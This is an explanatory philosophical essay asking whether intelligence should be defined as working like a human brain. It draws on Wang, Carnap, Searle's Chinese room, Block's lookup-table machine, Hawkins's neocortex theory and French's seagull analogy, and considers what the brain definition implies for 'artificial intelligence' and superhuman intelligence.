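# Should intelligence be defined as functioning like a human brain?

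## What is being defined, and what "like a human brain" can mean

Intelligence has no agreed definition, and people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often mean different things by the word. Some use the brain definition, on which a thing is intelligent to the extent that it works like a human brain. That makes it unclear which machines, if any, the phrase "artificial intelligence" covers. It is harder still to see how anything could be more intelligent than a person, since nothing seems able to resemble a human brain more than a human brain does. The main rival is the outcome definition, on which a thing is intelligent to the extent that it achieves the results it aims at, by whatever mechanism.

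The founders of AI did not define the field by the brain. In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues conjectured that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Minsky later called AI the science of making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, quotes both and remarks that Minsky could have dropped the last four words. Rapaport also thinks the word "artificial" deserves more attention than it gets, since it can mean "made by people" or "fake". He reads the philosopher John Searle's argument from biology as claiming, in essence, that an artificial intelligence is therefore not an intelligence.

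### Five things a machine could share with a person

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang describes any agent by three sequences: what it perceives, the internal states it goes through and what it does. He sorts definitions of AI by which of these sequences must be similar in a computer and a human.

A classic chess program, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a convenient test case. It searches millions of possible future positions a second, scores the ones it reaches with a formula its engineers designed, and picks the move that holds up best against the strongest replies.

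Wang's structure definitions are the most demanding. Given similar input, the machine must go through changes of internal state that match the brain's, and so produce similar output: $P_C \approx P_H$, $S_C \approx S_H$, $A_C \approx A_H$. Deep Blue falls far short of this standard. A grandmaster looks at a small number of continuations and relies heavily on recognising familiar patterns, and no stage of the program's search corresponds to the firing of neurons in a human cortex. Replacing the search with an artificial neural network would not be enough. Wang counts brain-modelling projects under structure but excludes artificial neural networks, because similarity to the brain has to be the main standard for the design, not just a source of inspiration. A chess program that met this standard would be something like an emulated grandmaster.

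Behaviour definitions drop the internal states and keep only $P_C \approx P_H$ and $A_C \approx A_H$. A familiar example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Wang points out that Alan Turing offered this as a sufficient condition for thinking and allowed that a machine might think differently from a person. Deep Blue also fails this kind of definition, in part because it plays too well. A machine that behaved like a person at the board would overlook threats, run short of time and play worse when a person would be tired. A program that had learned to predict club players' moves, including their blunders, would come much closer to meeting the definition than one that beats world champions.

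Capability definitions compare only single problems and their solutions. They require only that at some moments $i$ and $j$ the computer meets a problem like one the human meets, $p_i^C \approx p_j^H$, and gives a similar answer, $a_i^C \approx a_j^H$. A system's intelligence is then the set of problems it can solve. Deep Blue easily meets this standard for chess, but it is hard to say which problems require intelligence. If all of them do, AI is just another name for computing. If only problems that nothing but a human mind can solve require it, a problem stops counting as soon as a machine solves it, as chess did long ago. Wang adds that people tend not to call trying every possibility intelligent, even when it works perfectly, and Deep Blue's method is fairly close to this.

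Function definitions concern cognitive functions such as searching, planning and learning. Each function maps a problem to a solution, $a_i^C = f_C(p_i^C)$ for the computer and $a_j^H = f_H(p_j^H)$ for the human. The two mappings must be similar, $f_C \approx f_H$, but the particular problems and answers can differ. Deep Blue partly meets this kind of definition because it searches and plans, though only in chess, and it does not learn from a lost game by itself. How well it meets the definition also depends on how coarsely one describes the function. The description "take a position and return a strong move" fits both Deep Blue and Kasparov, but a finer description that requires them to prefer the same moves does not.

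Principle definitions cover the agent's whole history. One function maps everything it has experienced to everything it does, $A_C = F_C(P_C)$ and $A_H = F_H(P_H)$, with $F_C \approx F_H$. The usual candidates are forms of rationality, such as making the best possible decision given experience so far. Wang's own proposal, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is another. How well Deep Blue does depends on the principle. Within one game, it chooses about the best move it can find in the time it has. Judged over many games, it looks much worse, because it would play its hundredth game much like its first unless the engineers changed it.

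Wang treats these five as views of human intelligence from different sides. Each generalises into a different concept, so progress towards one need not be progress towards another. He rejects the idea that they are parts of one thing or routes to the same goal. He argues that even an accurate simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and human experience.

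### Which of the five are about the brain

Behaviour, capability and function definitions all take people as the yardstick, but they compare conduct, solutions or mappings, and accept any mechanism that produces the right ones. Someone who says that a machine is intelligent because it writes and argues like a person is therefore not using the brain definition, even if they call the machine "human-like". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It calls an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms.

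A structure definition is plainly a brain definition. A principle definition can be one too, if the principle is the brain's own. Suppose neuroscientists found the rule by which the cortex adjusts its connections, and someone defined intelligence as running on that rule. A silicon machine that followed the rule would resemble the brain in how it works, though in less detail than a neuron-by-neuron match. This definition adds a requirement to Wang's formula, which leaves internal states out, because the machine would have to produce its behaviour by following the brain's rule, not just match the results. "Choose the action with the best expected result" is a different sort of principle, because a brain may or may not follow it and a machine could follow it without resembling a brain at all.

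The brain definition can require a machine to match the brain in more or less detail, so a machine might meet a coarse version of the definition but not a finer one. Anyone who uses the definition needs to say how much detail has to match. If very little has to match, for instance only that the system somehow uses information to achieve its goals, the brain definition becomes the same as the outcome definition.

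### Terms for machines at and beyond the human level

Nearly all the standard terms for very capable machines describe what the machines can do. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Turing's, gave an early and influential definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

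That definition does not mention brains, but Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and supposed that people would probably build it in their own image. He declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by other machines, would use. One can accept either his definition or his prediction about the circuitry and reject the other.

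Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term that most people now use. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom notes that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators and chess programs beat us at their specialities, but he treats all of these as narrow, so a chess program such as Deep Blue is not a superintelligence.

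Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to the stage in between. Google DeepMind described it in 2025 as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In Wang's terms, this is a capability definition, like Bostrom's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the philosopher Susan Schneider finds a stricter standard in common use, which requires an AGI to behave indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. She doubts that machines must pass through such a stage before reaching superintelligence. Present chatbots already surpass people in some respects and fall short in others, and engineers would have to weaken some of their abilities to make them match us.

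Schneider's term "hyperintelligence" covers both superintelligences and what she calls savant systems, which exceed human ability at some things but fall well below it at others. The puzzle about the brain definition requires only a simpler sense of the word, so from here on "hyperintelligence" means intelligence beyond the human level.

Whether anything could be hyperintelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, as Wang shows with two of his five types of definition. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines more intelligent than people are possible and perhaps inevitable, since the machines' set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles, a machine that follows them may be more powerful than a person at particular problems, but Wang sees no further level of intelligence for it to reach. He suggests that beings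 that ran on principles wholly beyond our comprehension would be better called "artificial gods" than artificial intelligence.

### What a definition is for

Asking which definition of intelligence is true may be a mistake. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar confusion over "probability", and in a 1950 book he set out a method he called explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves some theoretical purpose. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. The first is to clarify, with examples and informal remarks, which use of the old word is at issue. The second is to give rules for using the new concept. Because the old concept is inexact, no single replacement is correct, and several may serve the purpose more or less well.

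Carnap gave four criteria for judging a replacement, all of them matters of degree:

- Similarity: the new concept can stand in for the old one in most cases, though not necessarily all.
- Exactness: the rules for its use are clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps in stating general laws.
- Simplicity: this matters least, and mainly decides between concepts that do about equally well on the rest.

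Carnap's standard example is "fish". The everyday word once included whales, and it works well for fishmongers. Biologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, which Carnap called *piscis* and which means roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Fishmongers weren't wrong about what the word meant, but the narrower concept was more useful for biological research, and that justified some loss of similarity to the everyday one.

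Peter Strawson objected that replacing one concept with another changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, Carnap answered that many such problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so replacing them with a clearer question is a gain. Strawson's objection still has some force here, because a person who has always used "intelligence" to mean brain-likeness can fairly say that a theory of achieving goals is a theory of something else.

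Carnap found that people arguing about probability meant either the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis or the long-run frequency of an event. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reports Carnap's view that no broader concept covers both. "Intelligence" might likewise need two concepts, one for how a mind works and one for how well it performs. There would then be little left to argue about except which one to call "intelligence".

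Both Wang and Chen apply the four criteria to intelligence. Wang holds that, to meet the similarity criterion, a definition must fit an ordinary human being, must not rule out non-human intelligence (people talk sensibly about intelligent animals and aliens), and must not include everything, since hardly anyone calls a sorting program intelligent. Chen's example of a definition that fails on similarity is the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. They differ slightly on how to combine the criteria, with Wang treating the choice as a compromise in which each researcher sets the weights, while Chen rules out any definition that is seriously deficient on even one. Under Chen's stricter rule, it would be harder for the brain definition or its rivals to offset weakness on one criterion with great strength on another.

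Carnap also distinguished three kinds of concept. A classificatory concept sorts things into classes, such as warm and not warm. A comparative concept orders them, as "warmer than" does, and a quantitative concept, such as temperature, assigns them numbers. Chen reports that quantitative concepts are generally the most fruitful and classificatory ones the least, but Carnap knew of exceptions in which psychologists defined a quantity by an exact test, then gave it up after finding no laws connecting it with anything else.

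The phrase "artificial intelligence" needs only a classificatory concept, a way to tell which machines qualify and which don't. "More intelligent than a person" needs a comparative one, and a definition can classify well but rank badly. Suppose someone defined "hot" as "like boiling water". That would separate kettles from ice cubes reliably enough, but it would also make boiling water the hottest possible thing. Molten iron would count as less hot because it is not much like boiling water. The brain definition seems at first sight to have the same structure, with the human brain in place of boiling water.

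## The case for defining intelligence by the human brain

Defining intelligence by the human brain, like defining "hot" as "like boiling water", requires a good reason for the choice of standard. The brain has a better claim to be the standard of intelligence than boiling water has to be the standard of heat, and several thinkers have argued for using it that way, or for something close to that. The simplest argument starts from the fact that people are the clearest known example of intelligence.

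### People as the sample

Writers on AI often define human intelligence "by pointing", as whatever most people have. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) object to this in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, because nobody yet knows how human intelligence works, either as an algorithm or as neural activity. But pointing can be a good way to give a word its meaning. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold", get their meaning in roughly this way. People called the stuff in rivers and rain "water" long before anyone knew its chemistry, and they were talking about H₂O all along, because nearly all their samples were H₂O. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. On his view, a visitor from Earth who called that liquid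 water would be mistaken.

The same reasoning leads to defining intelligence by the brain. People apply "intelligent" first and most confidently to one another. If it is a natural-kind word, it refers to whatever underlies the abilities of those human samples, even if no speaker can say what that is. Some process in the brain underlies them, so a machine that does not run on that process isn't intelligent, however well it talks or plays chess, just as fool's gold isn't gold. The ignorance that Dietrich and colleagues complain about doesn't undermine this definition, because neuroscientists may one day discover what intelligence is, as chemists discovered what water is.

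In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses this account of meaning for a more limited purpose. He argues that a machine could behave intelligently in every respect and still not be intelligent, and he expects critics to accuse him of giving the word a new meaning. He replies that something can pass all the usual tests for an X and still not be an X, because it does not belong to the same scientific kind as most of the things people have called X.

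The main objection is multiple realisability, the claim that physically different systems can have the same mental capacity. Block himself imagines people meeting Martians who behave just as humans do. The two species trade and learn each other's languages. Then their psychologists find that the two kinds of mind work differently, as if different engineering teams had designed them. To draw conclusions from English sentences, for instance, one team might write rules that apply to the sentences directly. The other might first translate each sentence into an artificial language that displays its logical form, which makes the rules simpler but adds a translation step. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent after all.

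The Martian example does not show that intelligence can exist without anything physical. Block and Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, distinguish the claim that every particular mental event is a physical event from the stronger claim that every type of mental state is a type of physical state. Someone can accept the weaker claim and hold that reasoning is a process in neurons when people do it and a process in something else when Martians do it. The brain definition needs something like the stronger claim, at least for intelligence.

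One reply is to define the underlying kind more broadly. Block suggests in a footnote that "intelligence" refers to whatever natural kind human information processing belongs to, provided that it belongs to just one and meets some minimal description. (Similarly, tigers might turn out to be automata but could not turn out to be ideas.) If human and Martian processing are two varieties of one kind, both species are intelligent and the reference argument still holds. But a silicon machine might also belong to that kind.

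The other reply is to accept that the Martians lack intelligence and have something else, which an imaginary critic in Block's paper calls "shmintelligence". This is consistent, but it makes the word "intelligence" much less useful. Shmintelligence does everything for Martians that intelligence does for people, so anyone choosing a doctor or a business partner would want a word that covers both.

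It is also unclear what the pointing picks out. A human brain is a mammalian brain, a network of cells and a system that learns from its mistakes, and each description puts it in a different kind. With water, chemists settled on the level of description that explained why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt. The comparable level for intelligence is whichever one explains learning, reasoning and solving problems, and it might be the chemistry of neurons, their wiring or something more abstract. The word "intelligence" might not even name one thing, just as "jade" turned out to name two minerals. The reference argument is a good reason to look inside people to find out what intelligence is, but it doesn't guarantee that what we find there will be unique to brains.

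### The neocortex as a learning machine

Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta, a company that aims to reverse-engineer the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The neocortex takes up about 75 percent of the human brain's volume. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, Hawkins argues that its regions do very different jobs but are almost identical in their detailed structure. He infers that they all run the same learning algorithm, and that whoever finds it will understand what is essential to intelligence.

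In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and adds that people with more sophisticated models are smarter. For example, someone who has never handled a particular water bottle still expects the cap to turn, make a small cracking sound and come off. If it turned the wrong way, the surprise would prompt them to correct their model. Hawkins believes that about 150,000 columns in the cortex each learn their own models, and that the columns use long-range connections to settle on one interpretation, a process he likens to voting. He calls this the thousand brains theory.

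Hawkins names three features of the neocortex that he thinks every intelligent machine will need. One is learning by rewiring. He holds that most learning comes from growing new connections between neurons, and that a neuron replaces up to 40 percent of its connections every day. Each branch of a neuron's input tree can recognise a pattern from as few as 15 to 20 active connections. Because the branches are mostly independent, learning a new pattern on one doesn't disturb the patterns on the others. He thinks this explains how people can learn from a few glances, keep learning all their lives, and not overwrite what they already know.

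The second is sparse representation. Only a small share of neurons is active at any moment, and which neurons are active determines the meaning. In Hawkins's example, 100 active neurons out of 10,000 represent "cat", and each stands for an aspect of a cat, such as being furry or having claws. Two unrelated patterns of that size would share on average only $100 \times 100 / 10{,}000 = 1$ active neuron, so a large overlap is a reliable sign that two things are alike. The brain can also hold several possibilities at once. If an animal moving in the bushes might be a cat, a dog or a monkey, the three patterns together use at most 300 neurons, and an unrelated fourth pattern would share only about three of them. Losing a few neurons does little harm, whereas changing one bit in a computer's memory can change the meaning completely.

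The third is embodiment, by which Hawkins means learning through movement. A person who meets a stapler for the first time picks it up, turns it over and presses it, and learns from how each movement changes what they see and feel. Hawkins says that every region of the neocortex combines movement with sensation in this way. The resulting knowledge of the object is like an engineer's three-dimensional computer model, which can be viewed from any side.

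A machine could meet these requirements without a brain. Hawkins says that future machines can ignore many aspects of biology, though not these three, and he reads even these fairly loosely. For example, an intelligent machine needs no physical body, because a program can "move" through the web by following links and opening files. In Wang's terms, this is a principle definition whose principles come from the brain. Hawkins also expects machines that think a million times as fast as people, and under his definition a machine with a more sophisticated model of the world than any person's would be more intelligent than any person.

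One can also accept Hawkins's definition without his three principles. The definition mentions only learning a model. It is a separate, factual claim that a machine must rewire itself, use sparse representations and move in order to learn a good one. His main reason for this claim is that the brain is the only example of intelligence we have, but a single example can't show which of its features are necessary. Crows make tools and solve puzzles without the layered neocortex that mammals have, so even among animals the neocortex seems unnecessary. Hawkins also supported his principles by arguing that the AI of the time could label images and recognise speech but could not reason, plan or act creatively. That description no longer fits the best systems, so it supports his principles much less than it once did.

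Hawkins could reply that he does more than copy the one example, because he explains what each feature is for. Sparse patterns tolerate damage and uncertainty, and separate branches stop new learning from erasing old. Any system that learns in a changing world will face these problems, so every intelligent system could plausibly solve them in similar ways. This is the best part of his case, but it makes the problems more important than the solutions. If sparse representation matters because it tolerates noise, a machine that tolerated noise in some other way would also have what matters. Hawkins does not try to show that there is no other way, which he would need to do to justify defining intelligence by the brain.

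### Searle's room and the powers of the brain

Anyone who knew the algorithm of the neocortex could presumably write it as a program, but Searle denies that running a program could ever be enough for understanding. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program used stored information about restaurants to answer such questions as a person would.

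Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He receives a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for choosing which symbols to pass back. He tells the symbols apart only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he passes back answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody reading the answers could tell him from a native Chinese speaker, yet he understands nothing. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

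Some of his critics answered that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another exchange bears more directly on the brain definition. It concerns a program that reproduces the sequence of neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man doing the same by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. He thinks it absurd to say that the pipes understand Chinese, or that the man and the pipes together do. He argues that they lack the brain's causal powers, the physical and chemical properties that produce understanding, and that a simulation doesn't have these powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't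 make anyone wet.

Searle's view is stricter than Wang's structure definitions because he doesn't think matching the pattern of internal states is enough. But it is more liberal about what a brain can be made of. He allows that Martians might have minds although their brains consist of different stuff, and calls this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He requires a thinking machine to have powers equal to the brain's, and says this follows trivially from the fact that brains cause minds.

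In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attack the argument's central premise. Their reply appeared in *Scientific American* in 1990 alongside a newer version of the argument by Searle, who states there as an axiom that syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) is not enough for semantics (meaning). The Churchlands object that this axiom is almost the same as his conclusion, and they offer a parallel. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have objected that a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room would make electromagnetic waves, on Maxwell's theory, yet the room would stay dark, so forces alone can't be enough for light. The sceptic would have been wrong, because the magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but it oscillates about $10^{15}$ times too slowly for anyone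 to see them. What people can imagine about a case they barely understand is poor evidence of what is possible.

Searle answers that electromagnetic waves are physical things with effects of their own, while formal symbols, considered just as symbols, have no causal powers except to produce the next step of the program. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of lecture notes, adds that his axiom is a logical truth because any system of symbols has endlessly many interpretations, so the rules alone can't fix what the symbols mean. This separates his case from Maxwell's. But a running computer is also a physical thing, with effects that the program on paper does not have, and Searle has to show that these are the wrong effects for producing understanding. The Chinese room shows at most that following rules by hand gives the man no understanding he can notice.

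The Churchlands agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and that it matters how a machine produces its answers. They ask which of the brain's causal powers a mind needs. Brains can also harbour slow viruses and smell bad when they rot, and to demand every such power would be "like requiring that an artificial flying device lay eggs". Only research can show which powers matter. As early evidence, they cite an artificial retina and cochlea that the engineer Carver Mead and his colleagues built from silicon circuits, based on the anatomy of cats and barn owls. The output closely resembled that of the real organs, though the chips used no neurochemicals.

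The Churchlands' proposal lies between Searle's position and Hawkins's. They thought that AI should copy the brain's parallel processing of millions of signals because machines that worked through symbols one step at a time were failing at tasks that are easy for brains, such as recognising objects. This argument rests on results, so it favours brain-like machines only as long as they perform better. The Churchlands add that other physical systems may also be able to exploit these advantages.

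Searle also writes about understanding, not intelligence. He grants that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities, though it understands nothing. Someone could accept everything he says about the room and still call a machine intelligent under the outcome definition, because of what it can do. His argument supports the brain definition only with the extra premise that intelligence requires understanding. Many people find that premise plausible, but it needs its own argument.

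### Block's table of conversations

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and his argument doesn't depend on any claim about biology or consciousness. The view is a careful version of the Turing test, and it avoids the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour, such as that a stoic can hide pain and an actor can fake it. A clever being can play dumb, but it still has the capacity to reply sensibly. And it is hard to see how a stupid being could pretend perfectly to be clever, since pretending that well would seem to require intelligence.

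Block then describes a machine that manages it. Two people typing for an hour could have an enormous but finite number of conversations, because English has a finite number of words and a typist can enter only so many in that time. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the second party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say each time. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on. The machine replies sensibly to everything for an hour, and a list of longer conversations would let it continue for longer.

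Block gives a rough idea of the size of the table. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues estimated that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose, quite arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100. The number of possible conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

Block also describes a smaller version that stores the conversations as a branching tree. The programmers write one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so only the interrogator's 50 turns multiply the possibilities. That still leaves $(10^{15})^{50} = 10^{750}$ branches. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. At one reply per atom, the tree would need more atoms than that by the sixth exchange, which requires $10^{90}$ replies.

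Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. He compares it to a man named Jones, who seems to hold his own at chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the brilliant play on both boards is theirs. Block adds that the machine would be no more intelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers at all. It is stupid because its processing is so elementary, however rich its output. Two systems could therefore have exactly the same behavioural capacities while only one was intelligent, so behaviour alone is not enough to make a system intelligent.

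One objection is that the table is so large that nobody could build it, so it tells us nothing about intelligence. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. This seems right, but it limits the argument's practical importance. Any real machine that converses well on any topic must use far less storage than the table needs, so it has to generate most of its replies in some other way. Good behaviour over a wide enough range is therefore still strong evidence that a machine is not a mere lookup table. The evidence is weaker over a narrow range, and Block suspects that a few stored trees plus some simple tricks might do as well in a Turing test as many bored or distracted people would.

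The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a better objection, building on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Intelligence could be defined as the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion, which would exclude the table. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, since human brains might only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some version of the table may pass. Still, limiting the resources a system may use is a much weaker condition than requiring it to resemble a brain, and it leads to definitions that divide what a system achieves by the resources it uses.

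Even if the process matters, it doesn't follow that the process must be human. Block claims that at least one kind of processing can't make behaviour intelligent, while the brain definition claims that only one kind can. Block's paper includes both the table and the Martians so that readers won't confuse these claims, and he doubts that all intelligent behaviour comes from a single kind of processing. In general, he says only that the processing must have a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and he admits that he can't say much more about it. Deep Blue's search is clearly more than a table, but without a better account of richness, it is hard to say whether the search is rich enough.

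In a couple of places Block comes closer to the brain definition. He describes a robot with a computer in its head that holds a complete theory of your psychology and deduces from it what you would say. He tentatively argues that the robot simulates your thoughts without having any. In another footnote he says that some such devices are unintelligent because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. If this were a general rule, it would make the human mind the standard again, though described coarsely enough for a machine to meet it. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with the Martians, who are intelligent even though their inner workings differ from ours. Without a positive account of richness, Block has no principled way to say how much mirroring is enough.

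Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, so his argument is about whether something is intelligent, not how intelligent it is. Even someone who drew the strongest conclusion from it, that only human-like processing counts as intelligent, would have no reason to think that more human-like processing is more intelligent.

### Seagulls and aeroplanes

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying aloft, because clouds and balloons do that without flying. They also reject having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. So they adopt a test instead. They will watch a real seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, and certify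 that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which. Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats, beetles and hummingbirds would all fail, because the test only detects flight like that of a Nordic seagull.

French uses the story of the islanders to criticize the Turing test, but it counts more heavily against the brain definition than against the test. The islanders say only that whatever passes their test can fly, and they reserve judgement about a helicopter that fails. If they had defined flight as working the way a seagull works, as the brain definition does with intelligence and the brain, they would have had to say that helicopters don't fly.

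French also argues that questions which seem to be about intelligence in general often depend on human experience. Most people think "Flugblogs" is an awful name for a breakfast cereal, but they find "Flugly" rather sweet as a child's name for a teddy bear, probably because it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". French thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could give such answers reliably. French (2000) went further, arguing that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a person could pass the Turing test. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer questions of this sort. If Turney is right, even very human answers don't prove that a human mechanism produced them.

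Hawkins answers the usual objection about flight, that aeroplanes don't flap their wings, with the example of the Wright brothers. They studied birds in detail, tested the shapes of birds' wings in a wind tunnel, and took from birds the idea of twisting the wings to bank in a turn. But they ignored birds when it came to propulsion and used a motor and a propeller. Hawkins thinks people will build intelligent machines in the same way, by finding out which features of the brain are essential and leaving out the rest. This is sensible advice for engineers, and it would have been good advice on French's island too. But the Wrights could choose what to copy only because they could tell whether they had succeeded without referring to birds. If flying had meant working like a bird, fitting a propeller would have counted as a step away from flight.

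Turing raised much the same worry about his own test in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he notes that the odds may be too heavily against the machine, since a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He asks whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does." He considers this objection very strong and answers only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the imitation game well. This fits Wang's reading of the test as only a sufficient condition for intelligence.

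If intelligence means functioning like a human brain, and thinking requires intelligence, then the answer to Turing's question must be no, because a process very different from a person's could not be intelligent. Yet most readers seem to find the question open, which suggests that the ordinary concept of intelligence does not require working like a brain. A defender of the reference argument could reply that people also once sensibly wondered whether water was an element, and chemists showed that it was not. But chemists could do this because they had found what explains water's behaviour, whereas nobody has yet found what explains intelligent behaviour in people and shown that only a brain could have it.

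## What the brain definition does to "artificial intelligence" and "hyperintelligence"

Someone who adopts the brain definition anyway needs to say which machines "artificial intelligence" covers, and the word "artificial" doesn't settle this. An artificial diamond is a diamond made in a laboratory, with the same carbon lattice as a mined one, whereas an artificial flower is made of silk or plastic and isn't a flower.

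The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point with two kinds of manufactured gem. Imitation diamonds are made of glass or some other substitute, while synthetic diamonds are real diamonds. He thought that AI researchers wanted to build a machine with a real mind, not an imitation of one. Linguists have terms for both cases. An adjective is subsective if the thing it describes still belongs to the noun's category, as a yellow flower is still a flower, and privative if the thing does not. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper on AI and law, raises the question of which kind of adjective "artificial" is in "artificial intelligence".

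The answer depends on the noun as well as the adjective. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, compared people's answers to questions of this form with those of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, but a fake watch is typically still a watch. Judging such cases requires knowing which properties a thing must have to belong to a category and which are only typical of it. A banknote must come from the issuing authority, whereas a watch only has to tell the time. The answer can also depend on context. A fake crowd of paid actors might count as a crowd, but a fake crowd of painted dummies probably doesn't.

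"Intelligence" could work like any of these nouns. If it worked like "banknote", a thing would need the right origin to be intelligent, and nothing that people built could qualify. If it worked like "watch", any machine that did the job would be intelligent, which is roughly the outcome definition. The brain definition treats it like "diamond", which applies to anything with the right inner structure, whether nature or a person made it. An artificial brain would then be a real intelligence, as an artificial diamond is a real diamond. A machine that gave intelligent answers by a quite different process would be more like a silk flower, which only looks like a flower.

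When people rated whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes", they tended to choose "Probably yes". Most of the language models that Ross and colleagues tested gave "Definitely yes". The human answer is evidence against the brain definition, because few people think today's computers work like brains. But the evidence is weak, because the raters saw the question without context and didn't have to explain what they meant by "intelligence".

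### Which machines are left

If intelligence requires matching a human brain neuron by neuron, "artificial intelligence" covers only artificial brains. A computer emulation of a human brain would count, and so would a working brain grown in a laboratory. Nobody has made either, so under this version of the definition, about seventy years of AI research have not yet produced any artificial intelligence.

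The brain definition conflicts with how people tend to use the term "artificial intelligence." Haugeland compared a project to wire and program an intelligent robot with a chemical company's project to brew an android out of organic materials. He thought the robot would probably be AI and the android probably would not, because an AI project specifies its product as a computational structure and the chemists' project does not. He did not base the distinction on whether the product is made of silicon or protoplasm. Under the brain definition, the android could easily be the better example of artificial intelligence, since its chemistry and cells might work much as ours do.

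The brain definition clearly excludes a classic chess engine such as Deep Blue, but it would be odd to call Deep Blue a fake. Its engineers weren't trying to pass it off as a grandmaster, and it beat one. It is more like aspartame, which isn't sugar but is a good sweetener. Whether Deep Blue has real intelligence at chess therefore depends on whether "intelligence" refers to a particular kind of thing, as "sugar" does, or to anything that has a certain effect, as "sweetener" does.

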